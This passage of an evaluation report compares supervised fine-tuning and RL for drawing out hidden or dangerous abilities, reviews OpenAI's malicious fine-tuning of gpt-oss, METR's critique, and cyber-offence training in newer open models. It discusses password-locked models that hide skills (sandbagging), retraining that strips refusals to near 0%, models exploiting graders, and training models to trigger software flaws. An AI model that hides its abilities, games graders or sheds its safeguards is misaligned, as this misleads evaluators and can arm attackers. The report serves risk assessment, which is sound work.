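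Greenblatt and colleagues also tried training with scores and no good demonstrations. In each of 50 rounds, one method generated 640 answers and trained on the best 64. It used 32,000 scored answers in total, whereas SFT had sometimes needed one demonstration. The method recovered most of the skill in programming and in criticising code. It did much worse in mathematics, because the weak model that the locked model imitated rarely answered correctly, which left little to reinforce. A model locked to give random output didn't improve at all. RL combined with mediocre demonstrations often reached a high score in fewer steps than RL alone.

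These experiments favour SFT over RL when good example answers are available. The locked model already had the skill, so training only had to bring it out, which is much easier than teaching a new one. The RL methods were also simple by current standards, and the researchers couldn't get the more advanced one they tried to work well. In one respect, though, the setup helped RL. The weak model had learned to imitate good answers, though badly, which gave RL more to reinforce than a naturally hidden skill might.

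*Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) cautions that password-locked models may be easier to unlock than models that hide skills for other reasons. *Towards Robust Model Organisms for Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) describes test models that better resist further training. Testers therefore can't rule out that a model would keep underperforming during RL.

### Performance when the task changes

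The usual argument for RL in general-purpose training is that its lessons carry over to new situations. Chu and colleagues tested this in 2025 with a card version of the make-24 puzzle and a game in which the model follows directions through city streets. They first gave an 11-billion-parameter Llama model some SFT so it would answer in the right format. They then trained one copy with more SFT and another with RL, using the same estimated amount of computation for each.

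In the card game, the jack, queen and king all counted as 10 during training, but as 11, 12 and 13 in the test. In the street game, the model trained with compass directions and then had to use "left" and "right". The table gives success rates for the card game and the share of correct steps for the street game.

| Test with changed rules | Shared starting point | After more SFT | After RL |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
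| Cards described in text | 11.5% | 3.4% | 15.0% |
| Cards shown as images | 11.2% | 5.6% | 14.2% |
| Streets described in text | 80.8% | 1.3% | 91.8% |
| Streets shown as images | 35.7% | 2.5% | 45.0% |

RL improved results on all four tests, while extra SFT made them worse. In the card game, RL gained only about three points, so its lead over SFT comes mostly from the harm the extra SFT did. RL did better when the scenery changed but the rules stayed the same. On 18 routes in cities around the world, the starting model completed 3, the model with more SFT completed 2 and the RL model completed 14.

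Part of RL's gain depended on letting the model try again after the checking program rejected an answer. Chu and colleagues varied the number of tries allowed in training while keeping the computing budget fixed. On the card game with changed rules, the gain was 6 points with ten tries and 0.5 points with one. Security tasks resemble the version with many tries, and written answers to biology questions resemble the version with one.

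Lin, Sang and colleagues (2025), in *Debunk the Myth of SFT Generalization*, replied that the problem lay in the demonstrations. They repeated the card game and added Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. A model trained by SFT to answer "up", "down", "left" and "right" scored zero when the instructions renamed the commands. It still solved 93% of the puzzles when the researchers gave it the new instructions but scored its answers by the old commands. Every training example had contained the same instructions, so the model had learned to ignore them.

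Varying the command names across training examples raised the score on tests with new names from 0 to between 84% and 92%, but it didn't help on harder puzzles. For those, Lin and colleagues added worked reasoning to the demonstrations. With both changes, SFT beat RL in 27 of 28 comparisons across two models and two games. On the hardest Sokoban puzzles, the Qwen model solved 40% after SFT and 10% after RL.

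Two problems weaken this evidence for SFT. The demonstrations with reasoning came from Qwen3-8B after the researchers had trained it with RL on the same games, so the compute for that RL should count toward the SFT total. At least one RL baseline was also poor. The Llama model solved only 43% of ordinary Sokoban puzzles after RL, compared with 99% after SFT, so this comparison mostly reflects RL training that went badly. Still, the results from Lin and colleagues make it hard to treat the collapse in the original experiment as a general property of SFT. *Why Does RL Generalize Better Than SFT?* (2026), which studies models that handle images, also attributes part of the difference to data and proposes filtering the SFT examples to narrow it.

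*RLSR* (2025) trained the same models on the same sets of instructions by SFT and by RL. For models with 7 or 8 billion parameters, RL scored higher on 12 to 16 of 18 benchmarks. For a 32-billion-parameter model, RL scored higher on 13 with one data set and on 9, no better than a tie, with the other. The RL reward came from a small separate model, and using a stronger one raised the larger model's counts to 15 and 12. The two methods still used different amounts of computation on the same data, and counts of wins don't show how large the differences are.

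### Faulty baselines

A comparison is also unreliable if the researchers run one method badly. Limozin, Durech and colleagues (2026), in *SFT-then-RL Outperforms Mixed-Policy Methods for LLM Reasoning*, found two bugs in widely used training software that had weakened SFT in many published experiments. The worse bug gave no warning and affected runs that process a batch of examples in several parts. The software used only the first part to update the weights, so much of the training data had no effect on the model.

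Fixing both bugs raised the average score of a 7-billion-parameter mathematics model from 48.3 to 54.0 on six benchmarks. Poorly chosen training settings lowered the score by a similar amount, 5.5 points. On a slightly different set of mathematics benchmarks, adding RL to corrected SFT raised the score from 52.2 to 57.0. This gain of 4.8 points is about as large as the error caused by either the bugs or the poor settings. A researcher who compared RL with the faulty SFT could therefore have reported roughly twice the true benefit.

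RL produced larger gains on subjects outside the training data. All the training problems were mathematics, yet the average score on three tests of science and general knowledge rose from 52.4 to 59.9. This supports the view that RL carries over well to other subjects, and this time the SFT stage was sound. But Limozin and colleagues added RL on top of SFT, so the higher-scoring model also received more training computation.

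The main purpose of the experiments was to test methods that mix demonstrations into RL from the start. Corrected SFT followed by RL beat all of these methods on mathematics, and the difference was much larger for Llama-3.1-8B, which had less mathematical knowledge to begin with. After SFT, the Llama model solved about 60% of the training problems at the start of RL. With the mixed methods, it started near zero and improved slowly, as the theory predicts when successes are rare.

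### RL alone, and how to divide a budget

RL without SFT failed outright in several of these experiments. Chu and colleagues' starting model wrote such long, rambling answers that the checking program could extract nothing to reward, and no run improved. Lin and colleagues' starting models rarely earned a reward, so the researchers gave them ten steps of SFT first. In *BAGEN* (2026), which trained agents to estimate how much of their budget a task would use, models with no SFT ended up answering "impossible" every time.

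These failures are weak evidence about the models that testers now use. In these three cases, much of what SFT taught was to follow instructions and answer in a form that a program could read, which recent open-weight models already do. Chu and colleagues likewise attribute DeepSeek's success with RL alone to its different starting model.

Too much SFT can also make later RL less effective. When Chu and colleagues started RL from a model that had trained on demonstrations for far too long, RL did not restore the model's ability to handle the changed rules.

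A tester must therefore decide how to divide a budget between SFT and RL. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) calculates the best split of a fixed amount of computation for a simplified learner. At small budgets, SFT alone beats RL alone, because RL learns almost nothing in its early steps. Detailed demonstrations get the learner past this plateau. As the total budget grows, the best share for RL first rises and then falls. For a given budget, better pretraining raises the best share for RL.

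The result about pretraining is most relevant to worst-case tests, because testers start from strong models. It suggests that RL should now get a larger share of the budget than the experiments on older, weaker models would support. But the calculation assumes that an SFT example and an RL attempt take the same amount of computation, whereas Chu and colleagues estimated that RL took about three times as much per training token. It also counts only computation, so it leaves out the cost of paying people to write demonstrations, which could shift the budget back toward RL.

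### The comparisons side by side

| Study | What was equal | What differed or went uncounted | Which method led |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Normann and colleagues | Starting model and practice machines | RL came after SFT and cost seven times as much in computing; no RL alone and no larger SFT run | SFT added more points; SFT followed by RL scored highest |
| Greenblatt and colleagues | Hidden skill and test problems | A few demonstrations against tens of thousands of scored answers | SFT, if the demonstrations were good |
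| Chu and colleagues | Estimated computation and starting point | Cost of demonstrations | RL, when rules or scenery changed |
| Lin and colleagues | Starting models and test games | SFT's demonstrations came from a model already trained by RL | SFT in 27 of 28 comparisons |
| *RLSR* | Starting models and training data | Computation | RL on most benchmarks, with a smaller lead for the largest model |
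| Limozin and colleagues | Starting model and training problems | RL came on top of SFT; no RL alone in the main comparison | SFT followed by RL |
| *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* | Total computation, in a calculation | Cost of demonstrations and expert hours | SFT at small budgets, a mixture at larger ones |

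## OpenAI's worst-case test of gpt-oss before release

OpenAI tested a larger model than most of the experiments above used and, unlike the researchers who ran them, was deciding whether to release it. On 5 August 2025 it released two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and the smaller gpt-oss-20b, along with an account of how five of its researchers had first tried to make the larger one dangerous. In their method, which they call malicious fine-tuning (MFT), the developer retrains its own model as a capable adversary might, to estimate the worst case before anyone outside can download the weights. Infosecurity Magazine quotes Eric Wallace, one of the five, as calling the study the "first of its kind" and its goal a rough "upper bound" on the harm that adversaries could do. The researchers later presented the work at ICLR 2026, a large machine-learning conference.

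The study covered biology and cybersecurity. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework also tracks AI self-improvement, meaning a model's ability to speed up AI research. The researchers left it out because gpt-oss was not close to the High level in that category and a little extra training seemed unlikely to get it there.

### The adversary and the comparison models

The adversary that Wallace and colleagues imagined has RL expertise and a seven-figure computing budget in US dollars, but could not build a model like gpt-oss from scratch. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that training the larger model took 2.1 million hours on Nvidia H100 processors. At the $2.29 an hour that Normann and colleagues paid for a graphics processor, that comes to $4.8 million, also a seven-figure sum, so computing cost alone would not rule out building such a model. The imagined adversary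 must therefore mostly lack knowledge, data and the money for the failed runs that come before a good one.

The team started from a near-final version of gpt-oss-120b and trained it further with the RL software OpenAI uses for its own reasoning models. One stage changed only the model's willingness to answer unsafe requests. Refusals fell to nearly 0%, while scores on general science questions held up. The team then trained the model to be more skilled in biology and cybersecurity, using separate runs for each. OpenAI had already given gpt-oss extensive RL on a broad range of tasks, so the researchers expected targeted gains and no dramatic change.

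OpenAI compared the results with o3, its own closed model, and with three open-weight models from Chinese developers (DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking), which it did not retrain. In biology it used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, to approximate what a determined person could get out of a closed model despite its safeguards. In cybersecurity it used the ordinary o3, because that model refused only 0.7% of the time.

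OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below High in both areas. If the retrained gpt-oss scored below o3, the researchers could argue that it was below High too.

### Biology results

For biology, the researchers trained the model with RL on specialist questions, with access to web browsing. They then ran four main tests. Two of them, ProtocolQA and TroubleshootingBench, test whether a model can identify what went wrong in a laboratory procedure. OpenAI built the other two with Gryphon Scientific, a biosecurity consultancy. One has long-form questions about biological threats, and a model grades the answers against rubrics. The other has multiple-choice questions on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people in a field rarely write down.

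| Test | Expert baseline | Retrained gpt-oss against experts | Against o3 | Against the other open models |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Long written questions | About 20% | Above | Below | Within noise of all three |
| Tacit knowledge | 80% for the experts' most common answers, 63% for an expert at the 80th percentile | Between the two | One point above | About level with Kimi K2 |
| ProtocolQA | 54% | Below | Below | Slightly above DeepSeek R1-0528 |
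| TroubleshootingBench | 36.4% for an expert at the 80th percentile | Below | Below | Significantly above all three |

The one-point lead over o3 on tacit knowledge is best treated as a tie. In the model card, which covers the released version rather than the near-final one, o3 scores higher on that test.

The expert baselines are less certain than their reported precision implies. On tacit knowledge, whether the retrained model beat the experts depends on which baseline is used. Wallace and colleagues describe the 54% baseline on ProtocolQA as the score of an expert at the 80th percentile, while the model card calls it the experts' consensus. Every model scored below both that figure and the median expert's 42%, so the discrepancy doesn't change the result. For TroubleshootingBench, OpenAI tested 12 experts on 52 questions, so each question is worth about two percentage points.

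The retrained model improved substantially on many of the biology tests, partly because it was more willing to answer. This was clearest on the long written questions, where the released model scored zero because it refused to answer and the retrained one passed the expert baseline. There were few refusals on the other three tests, so gains there must have come from the browsing tool or from better skill. In explaining why the cyber run did so little, Wallace and colleagues attribute most of the improvement in biology to willingness and browsing, so by their account RL on biology itself added the least. The released gpt-oss can already use a browser, so an adversary could get part of this benefit without training anything.

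SecureBio, a non-profit that works on risks from biotechnology, ran four more tests, including VCT. Averaged over the four, the retrained model scored about the same as o3 and roughly 3 to 5 points higher than DeepSeek R1-0528 with browsing. Because gpt-oss cannot read images, SecureBio used only the 101 VCT questions that don't need them.

Wallace and colleagues tried using more computing at test time. They had several copies of the model answer each tacit-knowledge question independently and took the most common answer, but the score stayed flat as the number of copies grew. Voting removes random errors, but it can't correct the model when it favors a wrong answer. If each copy has a 30% chance of choosing the right option and a 45% chance of choosing one particular wrong option, more votes make the wrong option more likely to win.

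The researchers also checked whether the model was weak in biology because of what OpenAI had left out of its training data. OpenAI had filtered out hazardous content and roughly halved the data from several biology data sets. OpenAI's o4-mini, a closed model without that halving, matched gpt-oss on general tests and did no better in biology. The researchers suggest that an adversary may therefore not gain much quickly by training the model on more biology text. I would put little weight on one comparison between two models that may differ in many other ways, and the researchers say that more training of that kind could have raised their scores.

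### How much the release added to existing open models

Wallace and colleagues concluded that gpt-oss might add a little to what open models could already do in biology without significantly advancing it. The other open models had no extra training and mostly no browser. This favoured gpt-oss in the comparison, so the conclusion that it is not a significant advance is safer.

TroubleshootingBench is an exception. Both the retrained gpt-oss and the original beat all three rivals on it by a statistically significant margin. Of the four tests, it is the one that memorised answers are least likely to distort, since its procedures do not appear online, yet it provides the weakest evidence for "no significant advance". OpenAI wrote and ran the test, so an outside check would be welcome.

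The conclusion also depended on timing, because gpt-oss would have looked like a larger advance if OpenAI had released it a month or two earlier. SecureBio compared it with DeepSeek R1-0528 because that was the most capable open model at the time, and gpt-oss performed better. Qwen3 Thinking and Kimi K2 came out while OpenAI was still testing. OpenAI writes in the model card that these two models were advanced enough that gpt-oss no longer moved the frontier of open models in biology.

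### What OpenAI did not publish about the rewards

Wallace and colleagues describe a reward only for the training stage that changed the model's willingness to comply. They do not explain how they scored biology answers during training, which model graded the written answers, or whether that model used rubrics. They give the hypothetical adversary's budget but not the length or cost of the training runs.

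These gaps matter because models learn to exploit graders, as Mahmoud and colleagues found with rubrics. If the model spent part of its training learning to exploit the grader, a better reward would have produced a more dangerous model, and the study understates the worst case.

Graders can also distort the final tests, but in the other direction. GPT-4o marked the short answers on ProtocolQA, and a version of o1-preview, another OpenAI model, marked the long written questions after OpenAI had checked that model's grading against a biosecurity expert's. A retrained model that had picked up habits these graders reward would score too high and make the release look more dangerous than it was, which is the safer mistake. Nobody outside OpenAI can measure either effect, because the company did not release the retrained models.

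In cybersecurity the reward is easier to guess, since each CTF challenge has a flag that a program can check. But the researchers don't say whether the model also earned partial credit. If it was rewarded only for finding flags, it would have learned nothing from challenges it never solved.

### Cybersecurity results

The training set had 264 public CTF challenges from high-school and collegiate competitions and from an uncategorised group. Wallace and colleagues used Cybench, minus a few challenges that overlapped with their other sets, to decide when to stop training. They kept the professional challenges for the final test. This design is better than that of several experiments above, where researchers picked the best version of a model using the same tasks on which they reported its score.

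The model worked in a simulated Linux machine with a command line, common security tools and a web browser. Solutions to public CTFs are easy to find online, so the team blocked the websites that o3 listed as carrying them, along with any page that contained the flag or, in most cases, the challenge's name. The team saw no cheating through the browser. Blocking can't remove any solutions in the model's original training data, but that problem affects all the models in the comparison.

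On the professional challenges, the retrained model scored slightly higher than the original, but the gain was within the error bars. According to the model card, the retrained model scored 3 points below o3.

Wallace and colleagues label their error bars as 95% intervals, but the bars run from the 5th to the 95th percentile, which covers 90%. True 95% intervals would be wider, so the finding that the gain is within noise still holds. The bars also leave out the uncertainty that comes from having a limited set of challenges, because they resampled only the model's attempts at each challenge and not the challenges themselves.

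I think the scoring measure is a larger problem. OpenAI ran each challenge 16 times and reported pass@12. If the twelve attempts are a random selection from the sixteen, a challenge solved once in sixteen tries scores 75%, and one solved twice scores 95%. Training that raised the model's success rate on a challenge from 30% to 90% of attempts would add only about one point, because the score would already be about 99%. Pass@12 rises mostly when the model begins to solve challenges it never solved before. Yue and colleagues found that RL does little to make unsolved challenges solvable but greatly improves reliability on the first attempt. A flat pass@12 is therefore compatible with a model that had become noticeably more dependable, which is what would matter to someone attacking a live network.

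The researchers also tested the models on five simulated networks, four easy and one of medium difficulty, in which a model had to chain several steps to reach a goal. Every model scored 0% without help, but the two documents differ on the results with hints. Wallace and colleagues write that all models scored 0% unless they had hints, which implies that some succeeded with them. The model card states that no model solved any scenario "unaided or with hints". Either way, the unaided scores can't show whether training helped, because they were all zero. But they give some reassurance about the models' absolute level of skill, since the researchers expected a security professional to solve all five scenarios.

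### Why the cyber training added so little

Wallace and colleagues point out that the two largest sources of improvement in biology were missing in cybersecurity. The original model never refused any of the cyber tests, so there were no refusals to remove. Browsing was almost useless. According to a classifier, the retrained model did not try to browse 74% of the time, and browsing turned up something useful for the task only 4% of the time.

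They then found that most of the model's failures had little to do with security. The model misjudged how long commands would take, mishandled its tools, made poor use of hints, abandoned promising approaches and guessed answers. The researchers conclude that the model's general skill as an agent limited it, and that OpenAI's earlier training had already raised that skill about as far as some extra security practice could.

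This fits the results, but so do other explanations. Normann and colleagues gained 14 points from RL on a much smaller model. Among other things, their model learned to finish attacks it had previously abandoned, a fault that Wallace and colleagues also list. It started from a much lower level and practised on unlimited generated machines of the same types as most of the test. The gpt-oss team had 264 challenges, and they concede that their data was small and patchy, with plenty of cryptography but no examples of previously unknown flaws in real software. More practice on more varied tasks might have corrected the same habits in gpt-oss.

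If the researchers are right about general skill, their estimate will soon be out of date, because a later open model with better general training would be more dangerous in cybersecurity even if nobody had trained it for attacks.

### Other ways of getting more out of the model

The team tried several alternatives to RL in cybersecurity. None added more than four points, and none would have brought gpt-oss up to o3's level.

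One method was supervised fine-tuning. An internal model, a precursor of o3, attempted the high-school and uncategorised challenges, and the researchers trained gpt-oss on its successful runs. In a second version, gpt-oss first reworded each message so that the demonstrations would look more like its own writing. Neither version improved performance.

Wallace and colleagues also tested scaffolding, the software around a model that organises its work. The model proposed several commands at each step and picked the best, which helped only slightly. The researchers used simple tools throughout and say that more elaborate arrangements, in which a model delegates parts of the job to other models, could raise scores. For the same reason, the model card describes the cyber results as probable lower bounds, which is in tension with the stated aim of finding an upper bound.

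The last was to let the model try again and again. Wallace and colleagues fitted this curve to their results:

pass@k = 100 × (1 − (1 − p)^(k^α))

Here p is the chance of success on one attempt, and α describes how much repeated attempts fail for the same reasons. If α is 1, the attempts are independent and this is the usual formula for pass@k. If α is below 1, each extra attempt helps less than the one before. From the fitted curve, they estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to reach 75% on the professional set.

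The number of attempts needed depends heavily on α. In an invented example where p is 7%, about 20 independent attempts give a 75% chance of at least one success. If α is 0.5 instead, 12 attempts give about a 22% chance, and reaching 75% takes roughly 370.

The figure of 367 is extrapolated from 16 attempts per challenge, so it depends heavily on the shape of the curve. The formula also assumes that the score approaches 100% with enough attempts. If the model cannot solve 30% of the challenges, it will never reach 75%, however many attempts it makes.

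Wallace and colleagues think the need for 367 attempts would probably deter someone attacking a live system, but that a well-funded group working in private, for example on open-source code, may be able to make that many. The private case is more worrying than it may sound. At a hypothetical $10 per attempt, the total would be $3,670, and the adversary they imagine has millions of dollars.

### Whether the study ranks RL above supervised fine-tuning

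Wallace and colleagues chose RL as their main method before comparing it with alternatives, and the model card attributes this choice to a belief that RL is the most apt approach. They describe their work on supervised fine-tuning as brief. They tried it only in cybersecurity and did not match its cost to that of the RL run.

The demonstrations also put SFT at a disadvantage. They came from the high-school and uncategorised challenges, while RL also had the collegiate ones. The released gpt-oss already did well on high-school challenges, so many of the recorded successes probably showed it things it could already do. The teacher was probably not much stronger than gpt-oss, since o3 itself beat the retrained gpt-oss by only 3 points on the professional set. Normann and colleagues' small model had a far stronger teacher.

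RL did not clearly work in cybersecurity, where its gain was within the error bars. Both methods produced about no gain there, so the results can't show which is better. In biology, RL was not compared with another training method, even though supervised training should in theory have its best case there, because what the model lacks is often knowledge. Wallace and colleagues similarly list as a limitation that many harmful capabilities depend more on knowledge of the world than on reasoning.

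### What a score below o3 establishes

Inferring that the retrained gpt-oss was below High because it was below o3 depends on OpenAI having rated o3 correctly, and there are reasons to doubt that rating in biology. In July 2025, less than three weeks before the gpt-oss release, OpenAI began treating ChatGPT Agent, a product that lets a model browse and carry out tasks, as High in biology. The High threshold was therefore not far above the models of the time. The retrained gpt-oss also roughly matched o3 in SecureBio's tests, so if OpenAI had rated o3 slightly too low, it would have rated gpt-oss too low as well.

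The argument is stronger in cybersecurity because OpenAI judged even its best released models to be well below High capability, and none of the models could complete a simulated network without help.

Wallace and colleagues describe their tests as only one part of the decision, which also depends on threat models and safeguards. OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group found that gpt-oss did not reach High. Wallace and colleagues also warn that if progress continued at the same pace, even small open models might reach High, and developers would then need new methods, such as ways to stop people from retraining a model for particular tasks.

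### METR's review

Before the release, OpenAI asked three outside parties to criticise its method: SecureBio, the computer scientist Daniel Kang and METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR (2025) published its account in October.

OpenAI deliberately kept METR's review narrow. It accepted recommendations about getting more out of the model or running additional tests only if they concerned catastrophic risk and the company could carry them out within 14 business days. METR did not assess the model as a whole or whether OpenAI should release it. It saw an early draft, a detailed description of the training data, and results and transcripts from a trial on o4-mini, the model on which OpenAI had so far tried the method. A question session followed, which lasted one hour according to the model card.

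METR also worked under a non-disclosure agreement that gave OpenAI the right to approve the published review. METR reports that its conclusions did not change, but that it removed one passage at OpenAI's request. The passage compared the published paper with an earlier draft on how OpenAI decides what counts as High.

METR made 17 recommendations and marked six as urgent:

| METR's urgent recommendation | OpenAI's response |
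| --- | --- |
| Check that ProtocolQA scores are reliable | Fixed an earlier version that had overstated performance and reran all the models |
| Train on material more like ProtocolQA | Added such material |
| Show how scores change with more computing at test time | Published a chart for one biology test, and a curve of repeated attempts for CTFs |
| State the assumptions about adversaries with few resources | Described its assumed adversary |
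| Separate refusals from real failures | Reported results for a version with only its willingness changed |
| Publish and justify the criteria for High | Explained why it kept ProtocolQA, but published no clear criteria |

METR counts the first five as implemented and the last as partly addressed. I find the fourth less satisfactory. METR had asked about low-resource actors, but the adversary that Wallace and colleagues describe has a seven-figure budget and expert staff. The model card mentions cost estimates as future work. The study therefore gives little idea of what someone with $10,000 could do, and many more people have that budget. METR adds that it was not asked about better-resourced adversaries either, or about a company that retrains the model for legitimate biology and publishes the result for others to build on.

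METR writes that OpenAI reported adopting nine of its 17 recommendations, but METR's own table adds up to eight. The model card gives no figure for METR alone. It reports 22 recommendations from all the reviewers, 11 of them adopted, and 12 urgent ones, nine of them adopted. METR's figures and the model card's can't describe the same list. If METR made 17 of the 22, the other reviewers made five, yet six of the 12 urgent ones would have to be theirs. OpenAI may have merged overlapping recommendations or judged urgency differently. The gap between eight and nine hardly matters, but whether a recommendation counts as adopted is a judgement that can vary with who is counting.

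The disagreement over thresholds matters much more. METR noted that o3 had already beaten the expert baselines on all of OpenAI's four biology tests except ProtocolQA. Much of the case for placing o3, and therefore gpt-oss, below High thus seemed to rest on one test of 108 questions. TroubleshootingBench, which OpenAI added for this study, later gave that case some support, since o3 also fell short of the experts there. One reviewer urged OpenAI to drop ProtocolQA from its thresholds because it covers real troubleshooting imperfectly. OpenAI refused, saying the test gave a safety signal that nothing else provided.

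METR asked which baselines a model would have to exceed to count as High, and why. OpenAI first answered that it decides through a holistic process. After METR raised the point again, OpenAI said that it had "internal pre-registered thresholds" for biology and chemistry, but it did not share the thresholds, the reasoning behind them or how it had registered them. The model card describes some expert scores as indicative thresholds, such as 36.4% on TroubleshootingBench, but does not specify how many a model must pass. METR suggested that developers publish their thresholds and keep them the same between releases, or at least show them to outside reviewers before testing begins. Without such disclosure, outsiders can check whether gpt-oss scored below an expert on ProtocolQA, but they cannot tell whether a score above an expert's would have stopped the release.

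## Training reports and outside tests of newer open models

Since OpenAI released gpt-oss in August 2025, other developers have trained stronger open-weight models with a great deal of RL, some of it on security tasks. A developer that spends millions of dollars on this does much of the training that a worst-case tester would want to imitate, and its training report shows how capable the model became. These reports are less useful for judging how much of the progress came from RL, because product developers rarely train the extra models needed for a comparison, and outside testers mostly don't retrain models.

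### Xiaomi's check for known software flaws

*MiMo-V2.6* (2026), a technical report from the Chinese electronics company Xiaomi, describes two open-weight models, MiMo-V2.6-Pro, with about a trillion parameters, and MiMo-V2.6-Flash, with 310 billion. The RL stage cost $2.6 million for Pro and $0.9 million for Flash, which is about the budget of the adversary in OpenAI's test. Only 4% of the RL tasks were security tasks. If these cost as much as the others, Xiaomi spent roughly $100,000 on security RL for Pro, not counting the cost of a strong starting model and of building the tasks.

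In each security task, the model gets a program's source code, a working copy of the program and a description of one known flaw. It must write an input that triggers that flaw. Xiaomi chose this skill because it regards triggering flaws as the foundation for other offensive work, and because OSS-Fuzz supplies tens of thousands of confirmed cases.

Large C and C++ programs can crash in dozens of ways, so the reward has to distinguish crashes caused by the intended flaw from other crashes. Xiaomi rejected CyberGym's comparison of the old and repaired versions because of faults like those Ding and Wu found in their audit. Incomplete repairs make correct inputs fail the test, and unrelated differences between the versions can change the result. Xiaomi also rejected language models as judges because their verdicts on the same input varied between runs.

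Xiaomi's own verifier passes an input if it causes the same type of memory error as the original crash, in the same function of the project's own code. The verifier takes both facts from the sanitizer's report on the original crash. Xiaomi writes the task description from the same report, so the description and the check can't refer to different flaws. The table applies the two methods to five possible inputs.

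| What the input does | CyberGym's check | Xiaomi's check |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Triggers the intended flaw, which the maintainers fully repaired | Pass | Pass |
| Triggers the intended flaw, which the maintainers only partly repaired, so both versions crash | Fail | Pass |
| Triggers another flaw in a different function, which the maintainers also repaired | Pass | Fail |
| Triggers the intended flaw, but the crash appears in a different function | Pass | Fail |
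| Triggers an unrepaired flaw of the same type in the same function | Fail | Pass |

Xiaomi's check gives the right answer in the first three cases and the wrong one in the last two. Memory errors often cause damage some distance from where they begin, so the fourth case is probably not rare. The report gives no error rate for the verifier, and measuring it would require tracing a sample of crashes by hand.

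Xiaomi's tasks also tell the model the exact function and type of error, which CyberGym's descriptions often don't. Evidence from smaller models suggests that this doesn't make the tasks much easier. In *Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026), almost every run that the researchers examined, including the failures, named the right function and explained the flaw correctly. The failed runs failed because the model couldn't turn its explanation into a working input, which is the step that Xiaomi's tasks give practice in.

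### What Xiaomi's training added

The best comparison in *MiMo-V2.6* uses a small model, Qwen3.5-9B from the Chinese company Alibaba. Xiaomi first trained it with SFT on recorded MiMo runs in coding, office work, visual design and security, then with GRPO on about 1,000 security tasks. The table gives the average success rate over three attempts at each task in an in-house security test.

| Version of the model | Success rate | Share of remaining failures removed |
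| --- | --- | --- |
| As released | 5.7% | |
| After SFT | 31.3% | 27% |
| After SFT and RL | 47.0% | 23% |

RL removed almost as large a share of the remaining failures as SFT had. Normann and colleagues found a similar balance on privilege escalation, although there each stage removed about two-thirds of the remaining failures. Xiaomi's RL gain of 15.7 points equalled the gain on a test of command-line work. RL added less than 9 points on each of the other nine tests that Xiaomi reports for the small model.

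An average over attempts rises when a model becomes more reliable as well as when it solves new tasks, while OpenAI's pass@12 mostly measures newly solved tasks. Xiaomi's 15.7-point gain could therefore come mostly from reliability, as Yue and colleagues would predict, and the average can't show how much came from new ability.

The comparison has other gaps. The test tasks resemble the training tasks, so the comparison doesn't show whether the skill carries over to other security work. Xiaomi didn't try more SFT or RL without SFT, and it didn't match the cost of the two stages. SFT covered four subjects, while RL covered only security. The demonstrations came from MiMo, which had already been through Xiaomi's expensive RL, so some of the gain attributed to SFT is due to that earlier RL. Lin and colleagues' demonstrations had the same problem.

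The starting score also depends heavily on the test. García-Carrasco's group ran the same released Qwen3.5-9B three times on each of ten CyberGym tasks, and it succeeded in 12 of the 30 runs (40%). Six of the tasks were easy enough that even a 4-billion-parameter model solved most of them. The rise from 5.7% to 47.0% on Xiaomi's test is an eightfold improvement on a set of difficult tasks, and it would look much smaller on an easier set.

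Xiaomi's charts show the in-house security scores of the two large models rising during RL. The final scores come after one more stage, in which the models learned from several specialised teacher models. The table compares these scores, in percent, with those of MiMo-V2.5-Pro, the previous generation, and GPT-5.6 Sol, a closed model from OpenAI.

| Test | What the model must do | MiMo-V2.5-Pro | MiMo-V2.6-Flash | MiMo-V2.6-Pro | GPT-5.6 Sol |
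| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| CyberGym, corrected by Xiaomi | Trigger a known flaw | 40.0 | 95.1 | 94.0 | |
| MiMo Cyber Bench | Xiaomi's in-house security tasks | 0.0 | 77.2 | 80.2 | |
| SEC Bench Pro | Trigger a complex flaw from a bug report | 17.7 | 47.5 | 66.3 | 79.1 |
| ExploitBench | Advance through several stages of an attack | 16.6 | 25.3 | 47.9 | 78.5 |
| ExploitGym | Build a working attack from a flaw | 0.2 | 6.0 | 17.8 | 30.3 |

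Pro reached 84% of GPT-5.6 Sol's score on SEC Bench Pro, a test close to the skill that Xiaomi trained, but only about 60% of its score on the two tests that ask for an attack. If OpenAI's safeguards blocked some of GPT-5.6 Sol's attempts, the real gaps are wider. The two MiMo models are level on CyberGym, but Pro scores three times as high as Flash on ExploitGym. Practice in triggering flaws therefore seems to have brought the smaller model up to the larger one on that skill alone, and CyberGym results don't show the larger model's advantage on harder work.

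Xiaomi's CyberGym scores can't be compared with the 85.3% that GLM-5.3 achieved, because Xiaomi used a corrected version of the benchmark. That version may be easier if the corrections included clearer task descriptions. The older model, MiMo-V2.5-Pro, scored zero on the in-house test, which is odd because it solved 40% of CyberGym. The in-house tasks may be much harder, or something else, such as their format, may have caused it to fail.

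### Supervised training alone in Feyospace-v1

SFT without RL can also produce large gains in security. *Feyospace-v1* (Li, W and colleagues, 2026) describes how a team of seven trained three open-weight Qwen models, with 27, 35 and 122 billion parameters, on about 164,000 recorded runs. They kept only runs whose success they had confirmed by execution. Averaged over the three models, success rose by 23.76% on the full CyberGym benchmark and by 10.49% on a pool of CTF challenges. Their Feyospace-s1 solved 63.24% of CyberGym and ranked tenth on its public leaderboard on 1 September 2026. Each of the three models ranked first among models of about its size.

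It is unclear whether those gains are percentage points or relative increases. Assuming Feyospace-s1 improved by the average amount, it started at about 39% if the gains are percentage points and about 51% if they are relative. Comparing each model with its starting model is still the most useful part of the work, because both share the same original training.

OpenAI found no gain from SFT on CTF runs when it tested gpt-oss, but it had 264 challenges to train on. Li and colleagues had more than 9,000 CTF environments and a far larger number of tasks built from recorded software flaws. Their gain on CTFs suggests that OpenAI's null result may have come from too little data rather than a limit of SFT. The Qwen models may also have had more room to improve than gpt-oss.

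The gains can't all be credited to SFT, because the team also altered the starting models' weights before SFT. There was no version with only this alteration, so its contribution is unknown.

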